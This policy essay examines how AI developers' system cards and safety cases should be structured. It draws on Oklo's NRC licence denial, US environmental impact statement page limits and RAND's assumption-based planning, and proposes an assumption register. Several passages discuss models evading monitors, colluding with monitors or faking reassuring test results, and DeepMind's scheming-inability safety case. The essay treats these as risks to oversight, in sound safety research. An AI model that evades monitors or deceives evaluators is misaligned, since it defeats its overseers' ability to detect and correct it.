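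The complaint that reports are shrinking fits the spring of 2025 better than the present. Anthropic's documents now run to hundreds of pages, and Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 cards, puts OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra at about 28,000 words. Google now publishes more regularly, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists at least seven cards published or updated between late August and early November 2026. But some of these are short because they refer readers to other cards for details. A reader who wants the full list of known limitations for Gemini 3.7 Flash has to open four documents, because Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, which refers them to *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, which refers them to the card for 3 Flash.

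### Accountability and the Gemini 3 report

Zvi Mowshowitz, who skipped parts of the Fable 5 card, has also criticised Google for disclosing too little. His complaints about the Gemini 3 Pro safety report came up in an 80,000 Hours interview with Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind. Google had reported persuasiveness only as odds ratios, so readers could compare models but could not tell how persuasive any of them was. It also gave no numbers for a cybersecurity test that was important in showing that the model had not reached a danger threshold.

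Shah was confident that the persuasion team had not tried to hide anything. He thought it had probably included the graph it considered most important, without considering how a hostile outsider would read the report. This is an example of how well-meant selection can do harm.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, made a broader argument for detail. Many readers want these reports to warn them of danger, and a company that has to publish its results cannot easily hide a dangerous one. Current models may well be safe enough, but outsiders can predict how a company will behave with a dangerous model only from how it behaves now. He added that researchers at other companies can use detailed accounts of tests to improve their own.

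Shah disagreed about the purpose of the report. He saw it as a record of a formal decision that the model is safe to release, and "less about providing enough details that people can independently check our work". He would rather have outside auditors look at the test examples and how the company graded them, since a score such as 10 out of 12 means little on its own. He also feared that companies would start putting effort into looking careful, for example by advertising 1,000 hours of testing after ignoring the results.

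Auditors with that access could find things that a published report would not reveal. But the company decides whom to admit and on what terms, as Anthropic did when it kept a veto over METR's two 2026 reviews. A detailed public report also allows people the company would not have invited to examine the safety case.

### Oklo's 694 pages

In March 2020 Oklo, a Californian reactor company, submitted a short application to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a combined licence, which covers both building and operating a plant. The application was for a 1.5-megawatt reactor called the Aurora at Idaho National Laboratory. The public files indexed in NRC's *Oklo Power Combined Operating License Application for the Aurora at INL* (2020) total 694 pages, of which the safety analysis report accounts for 476.

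Oklo's application was very short for a reactor. Traditional applications have more than 10,000 pages, Oklo's co-founder Caroline Cochran said in Reuters Events' *Oklo methodology reports help clear path for licensing a new generation*. She argued that with a few hundred pages, "all of those reviewing it could understand the whole thing", whereas large applications are split among teams. Moore (2021), Oklo's director of regulatory affairs, said in the presentation *The Road Less Traveled* that the new format gave "a clearer focus on the safety case" and that getting the application accepted for review cost under $10 million.

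The NRC's reviewers found large gaps within three months. They could have sent the application back, but they accepted it and devised a special first stage, which they expected to last five months, to get the missing information. Two topics stayed open to the end: the maximum credible accident (the worst accident that any single event or failure could plausibly cause) and the classification of the plant's equipment by its importance to safety.

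According to the denial letter, NRC's *Oklo Inc* (2022), Oklo never adequately explained how it reached the results of its accident analysis. It also did not support its claim that the reactor needed no safety-related equipment to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material. The NRC asked about these points in public meetings, written questions and audits. Oklo asked the NRC to pause the review in December 2020 and submitted two reports on its methods in July 2021. The reviewers found that the reports described concepts rather than repeatable methods, and listed eight areas that required more information. Oklo's revised reports, sent in October, added nothing substantial.

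On 6 January 2022 the NRC denied Oklo's application because the company had failed to supply information. It made no finding on whether the design was safe and left Oklo free to apply again. Much earlier, Diane Curran, a lawyer for citizen groups, had petitioned the NRC to revoke or suspend its acceptance of the application, arguing that the law did not allow the agency to disregard its own procedures.

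The NRC does not object to the application's length in the letter. The missing explanations might have taken 50 pages or 5,000, so the denial is not evidence that 694 pages were too few. It even gives Cochran's argument some support, since the reviewers found the gaps quickly.

Oklo's method of keeping the application short is more troubling. Moore described a policy of including "only a limited amount of information" about features of the reactor that do not affect safety. But which features affect safety was one of the questions in dispute. An applicant who leaves out material on this basis has already assumed the answer, and the reviewer never sees the material that might contradict it. An AI developer who left out the tests it considered irrelevant to a risk would create the same problem.

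Oklo kept working with the NRC. It told the trade magazine POWER that it could build on the application by adding information. It then returned to pre-application discussions for a much larger design, with a maximum output of 75 megawatts (NRC, *Oklo Aurora Powerhouse*). In 2025 the NRC checked part of a draft application and sorted its comments into gaps, items that needed more information and other observations (NRC, *Oklo COL Phase I Application Readiness Assessment Observations Report*). That August the NRC told Oklo that a new report on the reactor's main design criteria contained enough information for a detailed review. It issued its final safety evaluation of that report on 22 April 2026, according to Oklo's *Principal Design Criteria for the Aurora Powerhouse* (2026).

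The first plant is going ahead under a different authority, the US Department of Energy. World Nuclear News' *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor* (2026) reported that Oklo broke ground in Idaho in September 2025, and that in June 2026 the department approved a preliminary safety analysis that includes an accident analysis and safety controls. Oklo's *Regulatory* says the company intends to convert the department's authorisation into a commercial licence from the NRC.

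### The cost of making evidence legible

Explaining good evidence to outsiders is a separate task from gathering it, and can take a great deal of work. The people who ran a test know which failures came from a broken test environment and why they changed the grading halfway through. To give an outsider the same understanding, they have to write all this down and defend it. An expert who spent months inside a company might become convinced that a model was safe while the company still had no document that could convince anyone else.

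Shah's account of the Gemini 3 cybersecurity tests shows that interpreting and reporting results takes work. In one challenge, the model found an easier route than the designers had intended. Specialists judged that it could probably have managed the harder route, so Google counted the attempt as a success. The test without published numbers was still being developed. Shah thought it robust enough to support the decision, but if Google had published the details, it would have had to explain in its next report why the results were no longer comparable. He said that a test is ready for use in decisions well before anyone can write a paper about it.

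Wiblin replied that a cynic would find it awfully convenient that a test was good enough to clear the model but not good enough to describe. Tolerating longer reports would help, because Google could have published the unfinished test with a warning that it would change. Requiring a short, polished report makes it easier to justify leaving such material out. It also adds work, because someone has to select and condense evidence the team has only just managed to write down.

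NuScale, another American reactor company, applied for approval of a design with an application of nearly 12,000 pages, which more than 800 of its staff had worked on. According to NuScale, the NRC had already spent some 40,000 staff-hours on preliminary discussions. Reuters Events' *U.S. developers find their own paths through regulatory maze* reported that the company spent over $500 million and two million hours of labour developing the information for the application. That is more than 160 hours a page, although much of the time presumably went into engineering that NuScale would have needed anyway.

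The work a long document requires of readers can also count against it. If authors save time by publishing their material unsorted, every reader has to sort it, and a popular system card has many readers.

### Who has to read everything

The completeness argument shows that the material must be available to reviewers, but not that each of them must read all of it or that it must all be in one document. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025), a comparison by a non-profit concerned with AI risk, rated the detail in Anthropic's biological and chemical tests of Claude 4 Opus as high. It rated Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderate and found no such tests reported for DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic's account covered ten or more evaluations on pages 88 to 103 of the system card, so a biologist could check those 16 pages and leave the rest to other reviewers.

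Some reviewers still have to understand how the parts fit together, which was Cochran's objection to dividing up a 10,000-page application. The usual reply is to layer the documents, with a short one on top and the full evidence beneath. Shah's experience suggests that readers may not read the lower layers. When policy specialists told him they valued the detail in Google's safety reports, he asked whether they had read the papers that described the tests more fully, and usually they had not heard of them. Shah concluded that the detail did not really matter to them. Wiblin suggested that people read a model card because they are excited about the new model, and do not read papers at all. If he is right, moving evidence out of the main document makes it less likely that anyone will read it.

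Even a very long document may not let an outsider repeat the tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, found that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about model comparisons and whether test questions had leaked into the training data. But some of Anthropic's headline results came from internal tools, proprietary methods or model settings that are not publicly available. More pages could explain those methods better, but an outsider would still need access to them to rerun the tests.

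## The case for page limits, and the record of US environmental impact statements

A page limit can make a safety case short enough for one reviewer to read in full, which gives that reviewer a chance of noticing contradictions that specialists miss when each reads one volume. A limit of 50 pages, for example, also makes the author decide which risks deserve the most space, and a reviewer can see and dispute that decision. Without a limit, an author can give minor hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, the fault Haddon-Cave found in military safety cases.

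Authors decide what to cut to meet a page limit, so the value of a limit depends on how they respond to it. The longest record comes from the United States, where federal agencies have had page limits for environmental impact statements since 1978.

### What the statements are for

Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, such as permitting a pipeline or funding a road, before they commit to them. An agency that expects significant effects writes an environmental impact statement, which describes those effects and compares reasonable alternatives. If it expects no significant effects, or is unsure, it writes a shorter environmental assessment. It can skip both documents for routine types of action that normally do little harm. NEPA requires agencies only to study and disclose effects, so an agency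 that finds serious harm does not have to change its plans (Congressional Research Service, *National Environmental Policy Act*, 2025).

Full impact statements are rare. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), a study for the non-profit Clean Air Task Force, found that agencies had prepared neither an environmental assessment nor an environmental impact statement in 91% of about 32,000 energy-related reviews. The page limit on impact statements therefore affects a small share of projects, mostly large ones.

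### How the limit hardened

In 1977 President Carter told the Council on Environmental Quality, an advisory office within the White House, to write rules for every agency, and the Council issued them in November 1978. Agencies were to "concentrate on the issues that are truly significant to the action in question", as quoted in *Anatomy of an Environmental Impact Statement*. The Council suggested page limits as one way to cut paperwork. The text of a final statement would "normally" be under 150 pages, or under 300 for proposals of unusual scope or complexity. The word "normally" made the limits advisory, and the Council later called them "recommended".

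The Council's 2020 rewrite kept both figures and added a limit of 75 pages for environmental assessments, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's table *Agency NEPA Guidance Comparison* (2025). An agency now needed written approval from a senior official to go beyond 300 pages. This left a record of each exception, although the official worked for the agency writing the statement.

Congress put the limits into the Act itself on 3 June 2023, through the Fiscal Responsibility Act. A statement may have up to 150 pages, or 300 if the proposed action is of "extraordinary complexity", excluding citations and appendices. There is no written exception allowing more than 300. Congress also set deadlines of two years for a statement and one year for an assessment.

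In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Council to propose rescinding its central rules, and every version since 1978 lapsed on 11 April 2025, according to a memorandum by the Council's chairman (Scarlett (2025), in *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*). The Council made the removal final in January 2026, after receiving more than 108,000 public comments (Eos' *Plan to End NEPA’s Regulatory Reign of Terror Is Finalized*). The page limits survived because Congress had enacted them, but agencies lost the binding definitions of what the limits covered.

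Each agency now writes its own procedures, and the Council offers an optional template. The Interior, Transportation and Energy departments and the Army Corps of Engineers all adopted the same page figures. Energy, Defense and Interior replaced large parts of their regulations with guidance that, by their own account, lacks the force of law, according to Harvard EELP's *CEQ Draft Template NEPA Rules Analysis* (2025). But the Army Corps kept its procedures in the Code of Federal Regulations, and NASA did the same in July 2026. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed a rule with hard page limits in June 2026, according to the National Law Review.

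### What counts as a page

A limit in pages means little until someone defines a page, and the definition has changed several times.

| Source of the rule | What a page is | What authors may leave out of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Council regulations, 1978 | A page of the main text | Summary, contents list, appendices and other supporting sections |
| Council regulations, 2024 | 500 words | Citations, appendices, maps, diagrams, graphs and tables |
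| Council template, 2025 | A letter-size sheet in 12-point type, single spaced, with one-inch margins | Citations and appendices |
| NASA, 2026 | The same sheet | Citations, appendices, maps, diagrams, graphs and tables, except that an oversized graphic counts as one page |

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 (FRA)*, a set of questions and answers from 2024, explains the Council's 500-word page. Counting words stops authors from gaining space by shrinking the type, but leaving tables and maps uncounted gives them a reason to put findings there. The Council's 2025 *Agency NEPA Procedures Template* removes that incentive by counting any page that contains a table or map, but this gives authors a reason to move tables to an appendix. NASA's *Page limits* again leaves most tables and maps out of the count.

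The definitions of a page hardly differ for ordinary prose, since a single-spaced page in 12-point type holds roughly 500 words. But a document full of test results, such as an AI developer's evaluation chapter, may be half tables and charts, so it could meet a page limit under one definition and exceed it under another.

### Whether the statements got shorter

For four decades agencies mostly ignored the advice. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020) covers 656 final statements, with an average length of 661 pages and a median of 447. About 7% were within 150 pages and 27% within 300. The Council excluded appendices from these counts but included summaries, contents lists and some of the public comments with the agency's replies, which the 1978 limit did not cover. For the 2018 statements it also counted the main text alone.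 By that measure, 19% were within 150 pages and 51% within 300.

Even on that fairer count, half of the statements exceeded the figure meant for unusually complex proposals. A few very long documents raise the averages, including four statements on a communications network for emergency services that averaged 5,654 pages each. Statements grew by an average of 86 pages between draft and final version, largely because agencies added comments and replies.

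Zapatka and Landau measured how document lengths changed after Congress made the limits binding. They analyzed the energy-related documents in a collection of more than 120,000 that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had converted into machine-readable text. Following the Council's 2024 definition, they counted every 500 words of body text as a page and left out appendices. The mean length of an impact statement fell from 317 pages before the Act to 269 after it, and the median fell from 260 to 212. Environmental assessments stayed about the same length, probably because most were already within 75 pages.

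These figures are not comparable with the Council's, because the Council counted the pages of published files for every kind of project, while Zapatka and Landau counted words for energy projects only. Comparing the Council's median of 447 pages with the later 212 would wrongly suggest that the statements had halved in length.

A drop of 48 pages is modest, and compliance is still poor. Only 32% of the statements decided after the Act were within 150 pages. Another 33% were between 150 and 300 pages, which is lawful only for extraordinarily complex actions, and Zapatka and Landau do not report how many of those qualified. The remaining 35% exceeded 300 pages. This may be partly because Congress gave project sponsors the right to go to court when an agency misses a deadline, but not when it exceeds a page limit. A sponsor that has already received its permit also has little reason to complain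 about the length of the statement.

Zapatka and Landau describe the link between the Act and the shorter statements as correlational. They compared decisions before and after June 2023 and had no comparison group of similar documents outside the Act. Impact statements take years, so agencies had begun many of the later ones before the limits existed, which would make the Act's effect look smaller than it is. Other changes would make the effect look larger, since in 2025 the President, the Council and the Supreme Court all urged agencies towards shorter reviews, and the mix of energy projects may have shifted.

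Congress introduced the deadlines in the same Act, and an agency short of time may write less. Under the Council's template, an agency without an extension publishes its statement on the day the deadline expires, "in as substantially complete form as is possible". A lower page count could therefore come from better selection or from unfinished work, and the data do not show which. Zapatka and Landau did not examine the quality of the statements or measure whether shorter statements helped readers find more mistakes, the benefit that matters most for a safety case.

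### Material that moves to the appendices

The main objection to page limits is that authors will meet them by moving text to appendices, which no US limit has ever covered. Agencies already had very long appendices before the limits became binding. In the Council's 2013–2018 sample, the appendices to a final statement averaged 1,042 pages (median 423), more than the statement itself. Some of those pages were public comments, which agencies often attach to the final version.

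In 2024 the Council encouraged agencies to put technical analyses and data in appendices so that the public could follow the main text. It also suggested summarising earlier studies and linking to them, and giving each section a page budget in advance. By 2025 its template reserved appendices for bulky material that supports the analysis, such as data tables and statistical calculations. Agencies should not use them for further substantive analysis, because that would circumvent the limits Congress set. The Army Corps also forbids its district engineers to evade the limits by incorporating other documents by reference (Army Corps of Engineers' *Procedures for Implementing NEPA; Processing of Department of the Army Permits* (2025)).

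Supporting material is hard to separate from substantive analysis. Suppose an agency models how a mine will affect groundwater. The table of predicted water levels is plainly supporting data, but the paragraph explaining why the modellers assumed a wet decade is analysis, and a critic of the mine would want to read it first. An author can still put that paragraph in a methods appendix and honestly regard it as support for the table.

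Nobody has yet shown how much text moved from the body of statements into appendices after 2023. Zapatka and Landau excluded appendices because the limits do not apply to them, so the 48 pages that disappeared from the average statement may have gone there. A researcher could check by counting the words in appendices before and after the Act. Moving raw data to an appendix makes a statement easier to follow, but moving a step that the conclusion depends on does harm, because few people will look for it there. Word counts alone would not show which kind of material had moved.

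As a further safeguard, each statement includes a signed certificate. Under the Council's template, a responsible official certifies that the agency has made a good-faith effort to fit the most important matters within the page limit, and that anything treated briefly or left out was "comparatively not of a substantive nature". NASA's version describes the omitted matters as "comparatively unimportant or frivolous". The official signs for the selection but does not have to list what the agency left out, so a reader who doubts the certificate has nothing specific to check. Oklo's policy of saying little about features it considered irrelevant to safety created the same difficulty.

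The Council gave more useful advice on this point in 2024, when it suggested that agencies attach a scoping report explaining why they concentrated on some issues and passed over others. An outsider who thinks an omitted issue is important can then find the reason for the omission and dispute it.

### The Seven County decision

For years agencies had a reason to write overlong impact statements, because a project's opponents could ask a court to find that a statement had left something out. The Supreme Court weakened that reason on 29 May 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry mainly waxy crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board had approved it in 2021 based on a statement of 637 pages, with 3,000 pages of appendices (Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting”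 NEPA Decision*). An appeals court held that the Board should also have considered the effects of oil production and refining at either end of the line, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling.

Justice Kavanaugh wrote that earlier rulings had led "litigation-averse agencies" to take more time and prepare longer statements, as SCOTUSblog reported. Courts should now defer to an agency's choices about "the length, content, and level of detail" of a statement if they fall within a broad zone of reasonableness (Farella Braun + Martel's *Reason Rules in Seven County SCOTUS Decision*). According to Hogan Lovells' summary of the opinion, judges should not mistake brevity for lack of detail. The Court also observed that the 2023 amendments "strictly prohibit" reviews from taking too much time or being too long, according to Scarlett.

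An agency that writes a short statement can therefore defend it much more easily than before. In 2025, agencies won 22 of the 32 substantive appeals court decisions outright and lost three (Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*). These figures include the months before the ruling, so they do not show how much of the agencies' success came from it.

The threat of a lawsuit encouraged padding, but it was also the main way outsiders could make an agency address something it had left out. Agencies have meanwhile cut back public comment. The 1978 rules required them to seek comment on a draft statement, while the Army Corps rule lets district engineers decide whether to publish one. Opponents of a project may now get a shorter statement that they first see when it is final, and challenge it in a court more inclined to accept it. Being able to read the whole statement helps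 them little if they cannot object while the decision is still open.

### Europe's limit on share prospectuses

A share prospectus is closer to a safety case in one way: the company selling the shares writes it, and a national regulator has to approve it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2809* (2024), adopted on 23 October 2024, introduced a maximum length for prospectuses. According to the European Parliament, a share prospectus can be at most 300 sides of A4 when printed. The regulation entered into force on 4 December 2024 and took effect in stages, the last from 5 June 2026. It is too early to know what effect the limit has had.

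The lawmakers gave reasons that would also apply to safety cases. Some prospectuses had become too long for investors to use in making an informed decision, and they were expensive for companies to produce. The regulation also requires companies to present the information in a standard order and directs the EU's markets regulator to draft a common layout, including font sizes. A fixed order may help readers who compare many prospectuses more than the page limit does, because they can more easily notice a missing item.

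The exclusions are wide. The limit does not count the summary or information that the company incorporates by reference from another document. Companies with a complex financial history may add the extra information that their situation requires. Bonds and other non-share securities are exempt, because they include complex instruments for which the lawmakers thought a page limit inappropriate. In effect, the limit covers only documents that resemble one another. AI safety cases currently look more like the exempt documents, since developers have no agreed format and the tests change from one model to the next.

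### What carries over to safety cases

A federal agency is responsible for its impact statement even when the project's sponsor drafts it. In 2023 Congress told agencies to let sponsors draft statements under agency supervision, and the Army Corps requires its engineers to evaluate such drafts independently. Agency oversight is an imperfect check, because some agencies are close to the industries they deal with and some want their own projects to go ahead. But in a safety case the developer usually writes the argument, holds all the evidence and wants the approval.

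US agencies tended to write too much because a court might fault an omission. An AI developer that publishes a voluntary risk report rarely faces that danger, and a strict limit on everything it submits would give it an excuse to leave out awkward results. This is a good reason to limit the length of the argument but not of the evidence.

An omission is also more serious in a safety case. An agency that overlooks one effect on a river may still have good grounds for its decision, but if a developer overlooks one way in which a model could evade its monitors, the top-level claim may be false.

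The best idea to borrow from the environmental process may be its early consultation. Before an agency writes an impact statement, it publishes a notice asking the public which effects and alternatives it should consider. Similarly, reviewers of a safety case could see the proposed list of topics before the developer drafts anything. They could object to a missing topic while it is still easy to add, and the developer would know what the reviewers considered important before deciding how to use its pages.

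The American page limits are too loose for AI documents. At 500 words a page, 150 pages is 75,000 words, about the length of a book. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, at about 28,000 words, would fill 56 pages and meet even the 75-page limit for environmental assessments. A limit of 150 pages would constrain only the longest AI documents, and 300 would constrain almost none. Drug regulators, who also receive very large submissions, give page guidance only for the summaries.

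### A limit for an AI safety case

A workable limit would be based on the time reviewers have. Someone reading technical prose carefully, at perhaps 60 words a minute, needs about seven hours for 25,000 words, so one person can read that much in a day and reread the difficult parts the next. A 25,000-word limit is a guess, and regulators should revise it after the first few cases, but it is a better starting point than a page limit copied from environmental law.

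The page count should cover everything a reader needs to follow the argument from the evidence to the top-level claim, including definitions, the system description, the assumptions the argument depends on and any results that count against the claim. Tables, footnotes and passages from earlier documents should also count when the argument relies on them. Under a limit that ignored references, Anthropic could have kept its alignment assessment of Fable 5 very short while still sending reviewers back to an earlier report. A developer could either restate the earlier argument briefly or count the pages it cites.

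The page limit should not apply to test questions, transcripts, full results or descriptions of methods. Reviewers would need access to them, under confidentiality terms where publication would be dangerous. A passage can go in an appendix if the argument still holds together for a reader who skips it. Otherwise it belongs in the main text, and the reviewer should be able to send the case back until the developer moves it.

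The developer should also list the topics it considered and left out, with a one-line explanation for each. This list should not count towards the limit either, because an author short of space would cut it first. Reviewers could check the list, unlike the American certificate.

One page limit should cover the whole argument for a release. If each risk had its own page limit, a developer could split its case into eight short reports and recreate the problem of piecemeal approval that ONR found at nuclear sites.

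American agencies decide whether their own projects are extraordinarily complex, but a developer should not have that power. The body that reviews the case should grant any exception to the page limit in writing, before drafting begins, and publish its reasons. Where no regulator exists, an outside reviewer such as METR could make this arrangement a condition of taking on the review. The grounds for an exception should be narrow, such as a kind of safeguard that no earlier case has covered, because almost any developer can argue that its newest model is extraordinarily complex.

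Reviewers could also collect the evidence that the American record lacks. For each serious mistake, they could note whether it was in the counted text or outside it, and how long it took to find. If most of these mistakes turned up outside the counted text, developers would have moved too much of the argument there, and reviewers could tighten the rule on appendices.

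## The case for a register of assumptions

A page limit can shorten a safety case without showing a reviewer which sentences matter most. A 25,000-word argument may depend on a premise that its authors state once, in half a sentence, and never defend. An assumption register is a list of such premises in which the authors record why they believe each one, which claims depend on it and what would show it to be false, so a reviewer can start with the weakest.

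Safety engineers already write some assumptions down. Many set out their safety arguments in charts, where they can attach an "assumption node" to any step that relies on an assumption, according to *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025). A register gathers these notes in one place and adds the information a critic would ask for next.

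AI developers have done less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates the companies' safety policies, gave one developer 50% for clarity about its assumptions. The developer acknowledged that its safety cases would need many assumptions but did not say which. According to the assessors, a developer relying on automated monitoring might have to assume, for example, that the model's written reasoning is faithful, that the testers are skilled, and that the model and its monitor do not collude.

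### RAND's assumption-based planning

The method comes from military planning. In the late 1980s RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, was helping the US Army plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead. Planners usually predicted the most likely future from current trends, but this became unreliable as the Cold War ended. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) proposed starting from an existing plan and asking what its writers had taken for granted.

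Planners first identify the important assumptions, then work out which could fail within the planning period. For each of these, they define signposts, which are events that would show the assumption weakening. They can also take "shaping" actions to protect the assumption and "hedging" actions to prepare for its failure.

RAND defines an assumption as important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces, but this assumption was not important, because its operations would stay the same if it occasionally fought alone. Its assumption that its long-range weapons would work well was important, because the whole concept would be in trouble if they did not. James Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, named after the method, calls such assumptions "load-bearing". It illustrates the idea with a plan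 for a first date at a seafood restaurant, where the planner may worry about the weather and the traffic but never wonder whether the guest eats fish.

The RAND team found 23 assumptions in the Army's draft concept. The drafters had stated 15, and the team inferred the other eight from the documents and interviews. The team published a sample of nine and decided in retrospect that only the unstated assumptions in that sample were arguably important. This was the team's own judgement about a few assumptions, but it suggests that authors may find it easiest to list the assumptions that matter least.

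Some assumptions go unstated because nobody noticed them. Planners may also leave out an assumption because it is awkward to discuss, such as the Army's assumption that a separate Army would still exist in 15 years. An AI developer might, for the same reason, avoid writing down that its safety case depends on continued funding for the monitoring team.

RAND also warned about judgements that an organisation has come to treat as facts. "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" is an estimate from indirect measurements, though it sounds like a fact. Evaluators likewise infer "the model lacks situational awareness" from test scores.

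### The fields of an entry

Each assumption should be a sentence that could turn out to be false. "Oversight is adequate" is too vague, but an outsider can check a claim like "a second engineer reads every change the model makes to monitoring code."

The entry then lists the claims that depend on the assumption, by number or page, so that a reviewer who refutes it can see which claims lose support. The list also shows where parts of a case that look independent rest on the same assumption.

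The basis is the reason for believing the assumption, such as a measurement, an analogy, an expert's judgement or a previous document. The register should allow "none" as a basis. In its 2022 guide, ONR expected a nuclear safety case to identify its key assumptions, their basis and how sensitive the conclusions are to them.

The fourth field records what would show the assumption to be false, which RAND calls a signpost. The RAND team wanted signposts to be unambiguous and hard for an adversary to fake. Being hard to fake is especially relevant to AI, because a deceptive model might produce the reassuring result its developers were watching for.

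The owner is a named person who watches for the signpost and has the authority to act. ONR says that owning a safety case is not a "figure head" role and that any transfer of ownership should be formal, with the responsibilities clearly accepted. The same rule would suit individual assumptions, which can otherwise be left with no one responsible for them when someone changes jobs.

The expiry is a date or an event after which the authors have to justify the assumption again. A date may be enough for a nuclear plant, but an AI developer should also include events such as a new version of the model, access to new tools or use by more teams, since any of these can suddenly invalidate an assumption.

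### Why buried assumptions matter

Suppose a safety case depends on forty independent assumptions, each 99% likely to hold. The probability that all forty hold is 0.99^40, or about 0.67. For the whole set to be 99% likely to hold, each assumption would need to be about 99.975% likely, which leaves it a one in 4,000 chance of failure.

Real assumptions are seldom independent. The probability that all forty hold would be 0.99 if they always held or failed together, and 0.60 if no two could ever fail together, so the true figure must lie between these limits. That figure is the probability that the argument works as written, and the system may still be safe if the argument fails. But a reader who meets the assumptions one at a time, over hundreds of pages, will find each of them reasonable and may never notice how much doubt they add up to.

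ONR's inspectors have seen how an unsupported assumption can go unnoticed in a safety case. An early section states without support, for example, that two safety systems are far enough apart that one fire could not disable both. Later sections "treat the judgment as fact", and nobody ever substantiates it. A later chapter may cite the earlier one correctly, so a reviewer who checks the citation finds the statement where it should be and has to notice separately that nothing supports it. In a register, the field for the assumption's basis would be visibly empty from the start.

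### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents a false reading from a single sensor activated flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal tail.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation of MCAS and correct it with a familiar procedure. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause the movement. In the accidents, the same failure also shook the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings.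 Faced with several alarms at once, the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

Boeing had stated this assumption, and Indonesia's accident investigators found it consistent with industry guidelines. But its basis was weak, because the simulator test covered an easier situation than the one the pilots faced. There had also been a warning in 2012, when a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic, according to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020). Boeing's assessments relied on a response within about four seconds.

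In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit on each movement of the tail from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The Transportation Department's inspector general (2020) reported that Boeing did not submit certification documents detailing the change to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an international panel of aviation regulators, found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as one complete function in its submissions. The panel also found the documentation so extensive and fragmented that the FAA had difficulty judging whether the aircraft complied.

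A register entry for the assumed pilot response could have stated the 0.6-degree limit and expired when Boeing changed that limit. The entry's owner would then have had to justify the assumption again, and the FAA's engineers would have had one place to look for the change. This would have helped only if the owner was willing to report bad news, since people inside Boeing already knew about the slow response in 2012.

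### An entry for DeepMind's oversight premise

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case, which argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, contains a premise that would be a good test of a register. DeepMind stated it in a chart as "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm" and cited "threat modelling and examples" as support. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the outside reviewers looked for both and found neither. The closest they found was a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees had historically stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging or taking over the company.

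In the entry below, the first three fields come from DeepMind's paper and its reviewers. The other three are suggestions that draw on the reviewers' advice, except for the four-month period, which DeepMind gave.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | People under the company's ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm |
| Claims that depend on it | A misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. The top-level claim depends on this in turn |
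| Basis | An analogy with the oversight of employees. No threat modelling, case studies or data |
| What would show it false | Severe harm from an ordinary approved change at a company with similar controls. A trial in which staff get a harmful change past review. Less scrutiny for AI-written changes than for human ones |
| Owner | The manager responsible for reviewing and monitoring the model's internal use |
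| Expiry | Four months, or earlier if the model, its tools, its permissions or the teams using it change |

The reviewers offered two counter-examples. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to a powerful system caused the damage without needing exceptional stealth, because the ordinary checks failed.

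CrowdStrike is the stronger example, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half the $1 billion that the reviewers had set as the threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, and DeepMind's argument was about deliberate sabotage, so DeepMind could reply that its oversight has to stop people with bad intentions, not prevent every mistake. But a saboteur can make a harmful change look like a mistake, so a review process that lets through a disastrous error gives little reason to expect it would catch a disguised attack. The premise as DeepMind worded it also covers accidents, so CrowdStrike contradicts it.

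The reviewers also divided the analogy into three assumptions: that ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders in the past, that companies will oversee AI systems at least as closely as people, and that AI systems and people are similar in the ways that matter for oversight. DeepMind had listed reasons to doubt the second and third. Staff may trust an AI more than a colleague, a company may save money by checking an AI less, and an AI can act faster and on a much larger scale than a person. DeepMind published these doubts but did not resolve them, so a reader could see the premise and the case against it but not why DeepMind still accepted it.

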